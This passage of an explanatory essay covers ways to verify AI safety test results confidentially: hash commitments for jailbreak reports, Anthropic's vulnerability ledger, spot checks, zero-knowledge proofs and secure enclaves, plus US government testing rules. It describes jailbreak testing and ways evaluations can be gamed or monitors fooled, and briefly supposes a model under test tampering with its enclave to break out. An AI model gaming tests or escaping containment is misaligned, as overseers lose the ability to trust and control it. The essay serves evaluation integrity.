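2. She joins *r* to her report *m* and puts the result through a hash function *H*, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length. This gives *c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means "followed by".
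3. She publishes *c* somewhere that she can't backdate it.
4. After 60 days she reveals *r* and *m*. Anyone can hash them and check that the result is *c*.

If the technique is still dangerous by then, she can reveal *r* and *m* only to a reviewer, who tells the public whether they match.

A commitment is hiding if nobody can work out the report from *c*, and binding if Ines can't produce a different report that gives the same *c*. In *Komitments*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Gjøsteen (2018) describes hashing a secret together with a random value as a standard construction, and says that cryptographers can prove it secure under quite weak assumptions.

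Without *r*, anyone could work out a short report from *c* by guessing. A standard form might have three entries: one of 20 models, one of 10 families of jailbreak, and a success rate in whole percentages. That allows only 20 × 10 × 101 = 20,200 possible reports, and a laptop could hash them all in under a second to find the one that gives *c*. With *r* included, an attacker would have to try up to 2^256 values of *r* for each possible report.

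To cheat on the binding, Ines would need two reports with the same hash. For a well-designed hash function with *n*-bit outputs, finding such a pair takes about 2^(*n*/2) attempts. With 224-bit outputs, a billion computers each making a billion attempts a second would need about 160 million years to find one.

She could more easily mislead people by committing to two reports, one saying the bypass works on a forthcoming model and one saying it doesn't, and later revealing only the correct one. Readers therefore need to know how many commitments she has made.

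Even a plain hash would have helped in the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic had reviewed a report but couldn't confirm that officials were relying on the same one. Each side could have hashed its copy and compared the 64-character results by phone. A match would have shown that both had the same file, but not that officials had read it.

### Anthropic's hashes of unpatched vulnerabilities

Anthropic has used hashes in this way for software vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos Preview. It announced this earlier Mythos model on 7 April 2026 and let only selected organisations use it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that they couldn't describe over 99% of the vulnerabilities because these were still unpatched. Instead they published 15 hashes of reports and working attacks, including ones for web browsers, operating systems,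 cryptography libraries and a phone's lock screen. They promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of telling the affected party.

On 17 July, Anthropic's page still listed all 15 hashes without any of the documents. For a flaw that Anthropic had reported by the day of the announcement, the promised deadline for revealing the document was 20 August at the latest. It is unclear whether Anthropic met that deadline. Until it reveals the documents, the hashes are weak evidence because, as acknowledged in the post, the files "could be empty".

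Anthropic started a much larger public ledger of hashes on 22 May. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an entry. Each hash covers a document that gives the flaw's location, a technical description, steps to reproduce it, severity ratings and a hash of the code that demonstrates it. The listed fields don't include a random value like Ines's *r*, but the documents are probably too long and specific to guess, since even an outsider who had found the same bug would have to match every character of Anthropic's description.

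By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had published 7,349 hashes and reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects. It knew of patches for 629 of the findings. Anthropic's dashboard doesn't give a total for revealed hashes, but it lists public advisories covering about 100 separate findings. Maintainers decide whether to issue an advisory, so those flaws are almost certainly real.

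Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has checked the ledger from outside. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in June the ledger showed only 27 fixed findings, and that ten undisclosed findings had already passed Anthropic's 90-day limit. By September the ledger had 2,736 entries, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). It marked 202 as fixed and named the projects they affected. Another 245 were withdrawn and two were duplicates, which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings it had reviewed were real.

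Anthropic withdraws an entry when the finding turns out to be false, when the flaw was already known, or when someone edits the details and the new version gets a new hash. An entry withdrawn before its reveal shows only the hash and a date, so outsiders can't tell why it was withdrawn. In November Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many reported findings were duplicates of its own. The number of hashes is therefore a poor guide to the number of vulnerabilities.

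The ledger's dates are also weaker evidence than they look, because the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. Proving that Anthropic had a finding by a particular day requires a copy of the ledger that an outsider had saved by then.

The hashes have been more useful for holding Anthropic to its original severity ratings. Garrity reports that, of the findings maintainers also rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Each document includes the ratings as they stood when Anthropic computed the hash, so after publishing the hash, Anthropic can't quietly lower Claude's rating to match the maintainer's.

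### Test plans and spot checks

A testing team can commit to a plan as well as to a report. Before it starts, it hashes a document containing the requests, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and when it will stop. A reviewer who later reads the plan can tell whether the team dropped requests that the model refused, or loosened the scoring after seeing the answers. Because the hash doesn't reveal the requests, the developer can't train its model on them in the meantime.

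The team will also want to commit to the results, which may run to thousands of transcripts. A Merkle tree lets it do this with one published value. The team hashes each transcript with its own random value, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash is left, the root of the tree, and publishes that.

Combining the hashes of 1,024 transcripts in pairs until one root hash remains takes ten rounds. To open one transcript, the team gives a reviewer the text, its random value and ten other hashes, one from each round. The reviewer recomputes the root and compares it with the published one, while the other 1,023 transcripts stay hidden. Many refusals are short and nearly identical, so without the random values an outsider could guess them from their hashes.

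The reviewer can now spot-check the transcripts. If 5% of them are faulty, for instance because the team altered an answer or scored it wrongly, a reviewer who opens 60 at random has a 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one faulty transcript. The reviewer must choose the 60 after the team publishes the root, because otherwise the team could make sure those transcripts had no faults.

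For a test of this size, it is better to have an independent reviewer choose which transcripts to open, or to use a public lottery drawn after the root is published, than to calculate the selection from the root. Calculating it from the root would remove the need to trust the reviewer to choose at random, but a dishonest team could cheat by changing one random value. Each change gives a new root and a new selection, so the team could keep trying until the selection missed every faulty transcript. With 60 openings and 5% of transcripts faulty, this would take only about 22 tries on average. Making it as hard as breaking good encryption, about 2^128 tries, would require opening around 1,730 transcripts, more than the tree contains.

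Spot checks work well for claims about rates, because a team would have to falsify 5% of its transcripts to move a success rate by five percentage points. They are much less useful for checking a claim that no attack worked. If a team hid one successful jailbreak among 1,024 attempts, a reviewer who opened 60 transcripts would have about a 6% chance of finding it.

The check also can't detect test runs that the team left out of the tree. A team could run its test three times and build the tree from the run it liked best. A committed plan makes this harder to excuse but doesn't expose it. The developer's logs could reveal the extra runs, because they would show about 3,000 requests from an account whose tree has 1,024 transcripts. They could also reveal whether the team had made up an answer that the model never gave. But if the developer is a party to the dispute, somebody else has to check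 the logs too.

### Proving a model's score

In a spot check, the reviewer still reads some of the secret material. A zero-knowledge proof can avoid this. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone can prove that the program ran correctly and that the answer was 5, without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

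For an AI model, the statement to prove might be "this committed model produced this score on this committed test". The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and the testers publish a commitment to their questions and scoring rules. A public program then takes the weights, the test and the random values behind both commitments as secret inputs. It checks that the weights and test match the commitments, runs the model on every question, grades the answers and outputs the score. The prover publishes the score with a proof that the program ran as written. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or the questions.

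In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) present a system for proving that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated level of performance or fairness. It uses zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that people can check without exchanging messages with the prover. The researchers demonstrated the system on a sample of real-world models and say it can handle any standard neural network, though the computing required varies.

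In their method the test inputs are public. Keeping the test secret is harder, because whoever produces the proof normally needs both the weights and the questions. If the developer produces it, it should commit to the weights before receiving the test, so that it can't adapt the model to the questions. The developer would then have seen the questions, so the testers would need new ones for the next model.

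A model's answers also depend partly on chance. A developer that could choose the random numbers might run the test 100 times and prove only its best score. The program should take its random numbers from a source nobody controls, such as a lottery drawn after both sides have made their commitments.

Ines can't prove her jailbreak in this way because she doesn't have the model's weights. If developers digitally signed each answer together with the prompt and the model version, she could prove that she held a signed answer to a prompt she kept secret. This proof would need far less computing because it would check a signature instead of running the model. She would still need a trusted expert, or a grading program, to establish that the answer was harmful.

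### Google's proof about quantum computers

In March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a new attack while keeping the method secret. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a future quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve cryptography behind Bitcoin with far fewer resources than experts had thought. They write that earlier work on such proofs had mostly used already reported vulnerabilities to show that the idea was feasible.

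Their secret was a pair of quantum circuits, which are lists of operations for a quantum computer. Each adds two points on the curve, a step that the full attack repeats. One circuit needs at most 1,175 qubits, the computer's units of memory, and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, a particularly resource-intensive type of operation. For each circuit, a program hashed the secret file, tested the circuit on 9,024 inputs, counted the resources the circuit used and confirmed they were within the stated limits.

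The proof covers only this step, but readers can calculate the gate count of the whole attack. The attack uses 28 additions, each of which takes 2,700,000 gates plus 3 × 2^16 (196,608) for a table lookup. The total is 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million gates, within the 90 million that Babbush and colleagues state.

The proof needed 9,024 inputs, while Ines's reviewer needed only 60 transcripts, because the program derives the inputs from the circuit. A cheat could keep making small changes to a bad circuit until the derived inputs happened to miss its errors. If a circuit is wrong on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests is at most 0.99^9024, or about 2^−130, so repeated attempts are hopeless. The attack still works with a circuit that is wrong on up to 1% of inputs.

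Proving a test result for a language model would be much harder. Google's program took billions of processor steps. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations per token, so a test with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 10^17 operations. Even if Google's program took 100 billion steps, that is around a million times as many. Proof systems designed for neural networks are more efficient than the general-purpose one Google used, but they would have to make up for a very large difference in computation.

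### How Trail of Bits forged a better result

In April, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits produced a proof that passed Google's verification and appeared to show a circuit better than both of Google's, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Ryan had found mistakes in the program that checked the circuits, not a way to improve the attack.

The program didn't check that every operation in the secret file was of a valid type, presumably because each extra check adds to the computation a proof requires. Ryan used operations of invalid types, which the program carried out correctly but didn't count, and this hid nearly 6 million Toffoli gates. Another mistake let the circuit erase information in a way that a real quantum computer can't. Trail of Bits could have chosen a believable count instead of zero, and nobody could have detected the fraud from the proof alone.

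Google corrected the program, and the company's scientific claims still held. Ryan found the mistakes only because Google had published the checking program and good instructions for it. A company that proves a model's score should do the same, so that outsiders can examine everything except the weights and the questions. The proof also depends on the underlying cryptography. Babbush and colleagues note that their own proof uses elliptic curves, so someone with the kind of quantum computer they warn about could forge it. It is also unclear whether the unnamed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December affect such proofs.

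### The secret lasted two months

On 1 June the French researcher André Schrottenloher published his own circuits with open code. His most compact one uses 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates. That is slightly more qubits than Google's but about 11% fewer gates, based on the figures in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026). Anyone can now run his code to confirm that an attack of roughly this size is possible, without relying on Google's proof.

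Gidney (2026) congratulated him in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*. Craig Gidney had designed Google's improved method and co-written its paper. He hadn't expected the method to stay secret through the year, because his team had already published the key idea in a paper on a different algorithm. He now thinks proofs of this kind have negligible benefits, and concludes, "We should just publish openly."

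Gidney gives three reasons. Announcing a secret solution attracts more people to the problem, perhaps a hundred times as many in a field as small as quantum computing. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and spies also learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details.

The first two reasons are weaker for jailbreaks because many people are already looking for them. The risk of threats applies to any tester who publicly claims to hold a valuable attack. Ines could reduce that risk by publishing her commitment anonymously and claiming it after the fix.

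I think Gidney is too harsh about the benefits. For two months, people planning the switch to new cryptography had better evidence than Google's word, at least after Google fixed the program. Still, a proof doesn't show defenders how an attack works. Trail of Bits argues that a proof can show why they should patch quickly but can't replace publishing the details later.

### From a proven score to a safe product

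Even a flawless proof shows only that a certain program produced a certain output from certain secret inputs. The test may still have been too easy. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, FAR.AI's expert found universal jailbreaks far more often than random search did. A company could produce a valid proof of either result, and the two results would give customers very different impressions of the model.

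The proof would still be valid if the grader had made mistakes. If the grader was another AI model, the proof would also have to cover that model's calculations, which would take considerably more computation, and it still would not show that the model's judgements were right. To check those judgements, the testers could reveal a random sample of answers to human experts.

A developer could also prove the score of one model and sell customers another. The commitment identifies the weights, but the product may use different weights, instructions or classifiers. The developer would need to commit to all of these, then prove that particular answers to customers came from the committed system. If 5% of answers came from something else, checking 60 at random would again have about a 95% chance of catching at least one, provided the developer couldn't predict which answers would be checked. Proving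 even 60 answers from a large model could take a lot of computation. Secure hardware could attest to which system is running with much less, if customers trust the hardware.

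## Running confidential tests inside secure hardware

A secure enclave is a part of a processor designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. Outsiders who trust the company that made the chip can use an enclave to learn how a secret model scored on a secret test. This takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof.

Without an enclave, an outside test usually exposes either the tester's questions or the developer's model weights. The developer can read any questions sent to its servers, but it risks losing its most valuable asset if it hands over the weights instead. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights to keep a test secret.

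As a compromise, the developer usually signs a contract promising not to store the test questions. Isaac and colleagues, who work at Google, say such arrangements have long kept test prompts confidential. But the tester can't check whether the developer kept its promise, and questions can end up in training data by accident. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

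Someone who reports a jailbreak wants the developer to read it, so keeping prompts from the developer matters mainly after the report. When Ines retests the fix for her document-forging technique, she needs wordings that the developer hasn't tuned its classifier to block, and she would like to reuse them on the next version. Government testers may also have weapons-related questions that they can't show to any company.

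### A test from start to finish

Suppose Ines has written 300 new wordings, and the developer won't let her see its model or classifier. They could run the test like this:

1. They agree on a program that will put the wordings to the model, grade the answers and output the number of successes. Both of them inspect the code.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts the program. This gives that person the power to switch the machine off, but no other privileges.
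3. The chip produces an attestation, a signed statement that includes a hash of the software it is running. Ines and the developer each compare this with the hash of the code they approved.
4. If the hashes match, each of them encrypts their secret so that only this enclave can read it. The developer sends the model and classifier, and Ines sends her wordings.
5. The enclave decrypts everything in protected memory, runs the test and releases only the count, say 4 out of 300, with a signed statement tying it to hashes of the model, the test and the program.
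6. The enclave shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

The chip can sign these statements because its maker builds a unique secret into it and publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before running it, so the attestation covers everything from the start-up code to the test program. The attestation also includes a random number chosen by whoever requested it, which stops the machine's operator from reusing an old attestation.

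A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. To find out, Ines needs the source code and a way to build exactly the same file from it, so that the hashes match. If she can't do this herself, she can rely on others who do, since one honest person who finds and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program.

The developer may refuse to show Ines all its code, because the software that runs the model contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, provided the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list might allow arithmetic but nothing that sends data over a network. Ines would then know that the hidden code couldn't send her wordings to the developer, but not whether it ran the model fairly, because code that only does arithmetic could still make the model unusually cautious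 during the test.

### Three prototypes

OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes PySyft, software for submitting and approving code in such tests. In 2024 it ran a pilot with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Neither organisation risked a real secret, because the model was GPT-2, an openly available model from 2019, and the test was five rows from a biology dataset. The researcher running the evaluation could see the model's full architecture. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing time.

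A year later, in *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured what an enclave costs. They ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, in an Amazon enclave with ordinary processors. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations.

| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | 4 cores, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
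| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper's headline figure is that ordinary processors without an enclave cost 21.7 times as much to use as a graphics processor. With the enclave, the cost was about 48 times that of the graphics processor. Most of this gap came from the slow processors, since the enclave only roughly doubled the cost of using them. At these rates, a test with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would still cost only about $29 in the enclave and take a little over three days, compared with 60 cents and 41 minutes on the graphics processor.

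Enclaves on graphics processors should close much of this gap, though estimates of the remaining overhead vary widely. Schnabl and colleagues thought it might be as small as five times in a finished system. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, but they cite Nvidia, which makes the chips, rather than a measurement of their own.

OpenMined's 2026 pilot was the first to protect real secrets on both sides. It tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenMined doesn't give the model's size, but if it uses two bytes per parameter and fits in that memory, it has fewer than 40 billion parameters. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that AVERI, the auditing institute Brundage founded, tested the model first and Singapore's AI safety institute followed. AVERI's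 prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from an MLCommons reserve set that no model had ever processed.

Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, and the testers never saw the weights. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers, so they had much better evidence than a score alone. The public learned much less, because the paper doesn't report the scores, the number of prompts or the cost. The pilot shows that two organisations can agree on such a test and carry it out, but it provides no evidence about how safe Gemini is. The model also may not count as frontier, because it is a small model from 2025 and its performance was probably more than a year behind the best when Google announced the pilot in August 2026.

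Trask and colleagues acknowledge several security gaps. Rewriting Google's software to use only open-source functions was too much work, so nobody could inspect or restrict all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't fully reproduce the operating system, because each build includes Google's private signing keys. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

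An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test. It also checked the attestation and supplied code that nobody else could read. AVERI therefore had good protection against Google accidentally training on its prompts, but much weaker protection against a deliberate effort to get them. The protection against accidents is still useful because accidental leaks are common.

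Larger models will be harder to test this way. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s to hold its weights. The 2024 pilot's organisers warned that the timing of messages between processors could reveal information about the model. Trask and colleagues plan to work on multi-GPU clusters next. They say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, not computation. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on confidential evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

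### Linking the score to the product

A good test result is of little use to customers if they get a different model, so Schnabl and colleagues' design also runs the public service in an enclave. The enclave looks up the audit result in a public log, hashes the model that the developer loads, and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the audit result. Each answer then comes with a signed statement that links the model, the audit result, the prompt and the answer. Ines could show this statement to a regulator as proof of a jailbreak, and the developer couldn't plausibly claim that she had made up the answer or used an old version.

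As with a zero-knowledge proof, the hash must cover more than the model's weights. The company should hash a list of everything that affects the answer, including the classifier and its blocking threshold, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the software that connects these parts. Account monitoring is harder to include because it depends on what a customer has done across many conversations.

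If the list is complete, even correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt would change the hash and break the link to the old result. The company could restore the link by rerunning the test automatically, as an auditor might to keep a certificate valid. It could do this inside an enclave without seeing the questions, provided an automated grader can score the answers.

A related problem can arise if a developer tests a compressed copy because the full model doesn't fit in the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues' system can prove that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but not that the two behave alike. In their experiment, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9%, although part of the difference came from other settings.

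### What Anthropic is building

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes early research into running Claude so that customers' data and the model's weights stay encrypted except during processing. A small "loader" program decrypts the data and passes it to the chips that run the model. A separate server releases the decryption keys only after the loader's machine proves it is running approved code. The rest of the system, which engineers change often, stays outside the protected part. Some AI chips don't fully support confidential computing, so Anthropic still relies on its cloud providers for physical security and some of the software that separates machines.

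The design aims to keep data secret, not to prove which safeguards were active when a customer got an answer. Two of the ideas Anthropic is exploring, neither of which it has committed to, could help provide that proof. The loader might refuse to run the model without a signature from a safety classifier, and outside organisations might check the loader's code and run their own key servers. An auditor with such a server could withhold the keys if the company removed the classifier check.

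In October 2026 Anthropic took over the technology and staff of Opaque Systems, which makes software for processing sensitive data inside secure hardware. Kovacs (2026) calls the deal an acquisition in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*. Anthropic was already an Opaque customer in May (SiliconANGLE, 2026). LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) links the deal to securing the work of AI agents. Opaque's engineers could also build systems for outside testers, but there is no sign yet that Anthropic plans this.

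### Ways an enclave can fail

If someone extracts the chip's secret, or the chipmaker mishandles the keys that certify its chips, a fake enclave could produce a valid attestation and collect both the model and the test. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Amazon supplied both the secure hardware and the cloud. Amazon also builds its own models, so a rival might not want to rely on it.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several companies. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. If each of three systems had an independent 5% chance of being broken, the chance that all three were broken would be about 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one could leak the secrets would be about 14%.

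Researchers have broken enclaves several times. The attacks that Schnabl and colleagues cite include reading patterns in encrypted memory, interrupting the processor at chosen moments and giving it false information about where data is stored. Such attacks generally require control of the host machine or physical access to it, which a cloud provider has. Users can reject chips that run outdated firmware, but this doesn't protect them from undisclosed flaws. It would be safer to put the machine in a data centre that neither the developer nor the tester controls.

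An attestation also doesn't show that the approved code is safe. If the software includes a remote login, for example, an administrator could change the program after the chip has signed its hash. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model under test tampered with its surroundings, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. But the checks they describe run as the software loads, so catching later tampering would need extra monitoring. Testers shouldn't count on an enclave to contain a model that is trying to break out.

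Even a perfect enclave reveals some information with each result. A score out of 1,000 contains at most 10 bits (log₂ 1,001 ≈ 10). The compressed Llama model contains about 32 billion bits, so a tester would need more than 3 billion runs to extract it through such scores. Full answers reveal much more, and Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users could still extract information about a model by prompting it repeatedly.

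A developer can learn about the test in a similar way. If it submits a version that refuses every question about passports and the safety score rises, the test probably includes questions about passports. It can also submit many versions and publish the best score, as one company did when it tried 27 private models on the public ranking Chatbot Arena. If all 27 versions had a 90% chance of passing each of 1,000 questions, the best one would score about 92% by luck alone. The enclave could limit the number of runs, report only pass or fail, and record every run in a public log.

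A separate system could check the answers for secrets before they leave the enclave. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an experimental set-up on an H100, with attestations from both the main processor and the graphics processor. The set-up uses a second AI model from a different company to monitor and paraphrase text. A monitor like this might catch an obvious leak, but a developer that wrote the hidden code could probably disguise the information.

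Strong confidentiality also creates a risk of misuse. If a developer switches off a model's safeguards for a test and can't see the prompts or answers, a dishonest tester could use the session to get help with a weapon. The developer would still need to vet the tester.

### Simpler ways to protect both secrets

Three simpler arrangements need no special chips:

| Arrangement | Could the developer see the questions? | Could the tester take the model? | What the tester must trust |
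| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure room at the developer | Yes, by recording its own machine | Only by getting data out of the room | That nobody is recording and the right model is loaded |
| Vetted person with restricted access | Usually | Depends on the access given | The developer's promise not to store or use the questions |
| Developer runs the test while the tester watches | Yes, once the test starts | No | That the staff run the right model and report every answer |
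| Secure enclave | Not if it works as designed | Not if it works as designed | The chip maker and any code the tester can't inspect |

In a secure room, the tester uses the developer's computer, leaves phones and storage devices outside, and takes away only notes that the developer has checked. This protects the model well but does little to protect the test questions. METR's team at Anthropic works in a similar way but has much wider access than a tester in such a room would need.

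Giving a vetted person restricted access is more flexible than testing inside an enclave. CAISI and UK AISI work with Anthropic this way, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact during critical phases. An expert can study each refusal and change the attack, which is hard to do in an enclave if both sides must approve every program before it runs. The main danger is that the tester leaks something or loses a password. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends giving testers only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. The work, which Google supported, draws on three workshops and advice from 39 experts.

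The third arrangement would probably be enough for Ines's retest. The developer could publish a hash of its model and classifier the day before the retest, and its staff would run her 300 wordings while she watched. To check that the developer had used the real product, Ines could send some of the wordings from an ordinary account and compare the success rates.

She would need new wordings for the next test, but writing them would probably take less work than negotiating and reviewing the code for an enclave. An enclave makes more sense when the questions are hard to replace or too sensitive to show the developer. An example is a set of questions that biologists spent months writing and want to use on several companies' models.

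## Government testing and the legal rules on disclosure

Some test questions are too sensitive to show a developer because they draw on secret knowledge of weapons or hacking, and only cleared government staff can write them or judge the answers. In principle, a government could also test a reported jailbreak, keep the technique secret and tell the public whether it works. CAISI and UK AISI have much of the access they would need to do this. But they depend on companies' cooperation, and since June 2026 the US government has kept much of its testing process secret.

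### How the two institutes get access

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part.

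Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions helps show how much a jailbreak matters. If a model can't write a working attack even without safeguards, a jailbreak is unlikely to change that. If it can, the testers know what the safeguards need to prevent, but they still have to attack the finished product to find out whether the safeguards work.

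The British government set up UK AISI without any legal power to demand a model, so it also relies on developers' goodwill. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. The $10 million would pay for at most ten AAL-2 audits at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate.

### A published test and an unpublished one

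The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results on 23 July. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests of hacking ability.

One test used 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never turned a flaw into the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven.

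The institutes published the counts, so readers can judge these results. One success in ten gives a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 45%, and six in ten gives one from 26% to 88%. The intervals overlap, so the network test alone is fairly weak evidence of a gap between Kimi K3 and the model that succeeded six times. The gap between 0 and 20 out of 41 is much too large to be due to chance. The institutes also warned that the simulated network had no defenders and that they had turned off the American models' external safeguards to measure what those models could do.

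CAISI's test of Claude Fable 5's safeguards is known only through Anthropic, which reported that CAISI's researchers found them "extraordinarily strong".

| | Kimi K3's hacking ability | Claude Fable 5's safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reported the result | The two institutes | Anthropic |
| Tasks | 41 browser flaws and a 32-step network attack | Not published |
| Attempts | Ten on the network | Not published |
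| Result | Scores, some with confidence intervals | A two-word verdict on the old and new safeguards |
| Limits of the test | Described in detail | Not published |

CAISI could have filled in most of the right-hand column without revealing any prompts. Readers would have learned far more than they did from the verdict if they had known the number of attempts, the testers' skill and the share of harmless requests that the new classifier blocked.

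The difference follows partly from CAISI's instructions. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, as NIST explained when CAISI published its first tests of DeepSeek's models in 2025. CAISI later found that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the leading American models by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The public therefore gets detailed results about the weaknesses of Chinese models, but usually has to ask American developers about the weaknesses of their own. This imbalance doesn't make the evaluations of Chinese models wrong, and outsiders can check some of them.

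In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports. Gizmodo's summary of the story names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The Kimi K3 results came out about six weeks after the reported order, so the ban either had exceptions or took time to apply. By November, ABC News reported, the centre had stopped publishing its research.

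### Executive Order 14409

The order Budd mentioned in his letter is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the Fable 5 directive. It created a voluntary review of new models and a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

A developer with a promising new model would go through the review roughly like this:

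1. The developer asks the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, by comparing the model's hacking abilities with a classified threshold.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies.

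The developer can refuse at any stage, and the order rules out using this section to create a licensing requirement. However, the Commerce Department soon showed that it could shut a model down under export law. The Next Web argues that the secret thresholds and the 30-day preview in practice create a gate that companies can't publicly challenge. A developer could reasonably worry that refusing a voluntary review would count against it if officials later heard about a jailbreak.

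The tests and the threshold are classified, and the White House has declined to publish the rules for the review, although they are unclassified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials completed these rules by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Smaller companies didn't get the chance to comment, and Nolan (2026) reports that critics fear the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start.

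Some of the contents have leaked. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the rules cover only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but don't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Several officials would carry out the review, rather than a single office.

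The rules exclude open models. This leaves a large gap, because a check before release is most valuable when the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the rules under the Freedom of Information Act. The government gave the group 132 pages of records in September, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). But in the autumn the government declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

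The test questions are worth keeping secret because developers could train on them and foreign governments could learn what the NSA finds hard. The case for keeping the threshold secret is weaker, although publishing it might help a developer keep a model just below it. The case is weakest for the procedure, because an attacker would gain nothing from knowing who decides, how long they have and how a company can object.

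### The clearinghouse is for software bugs

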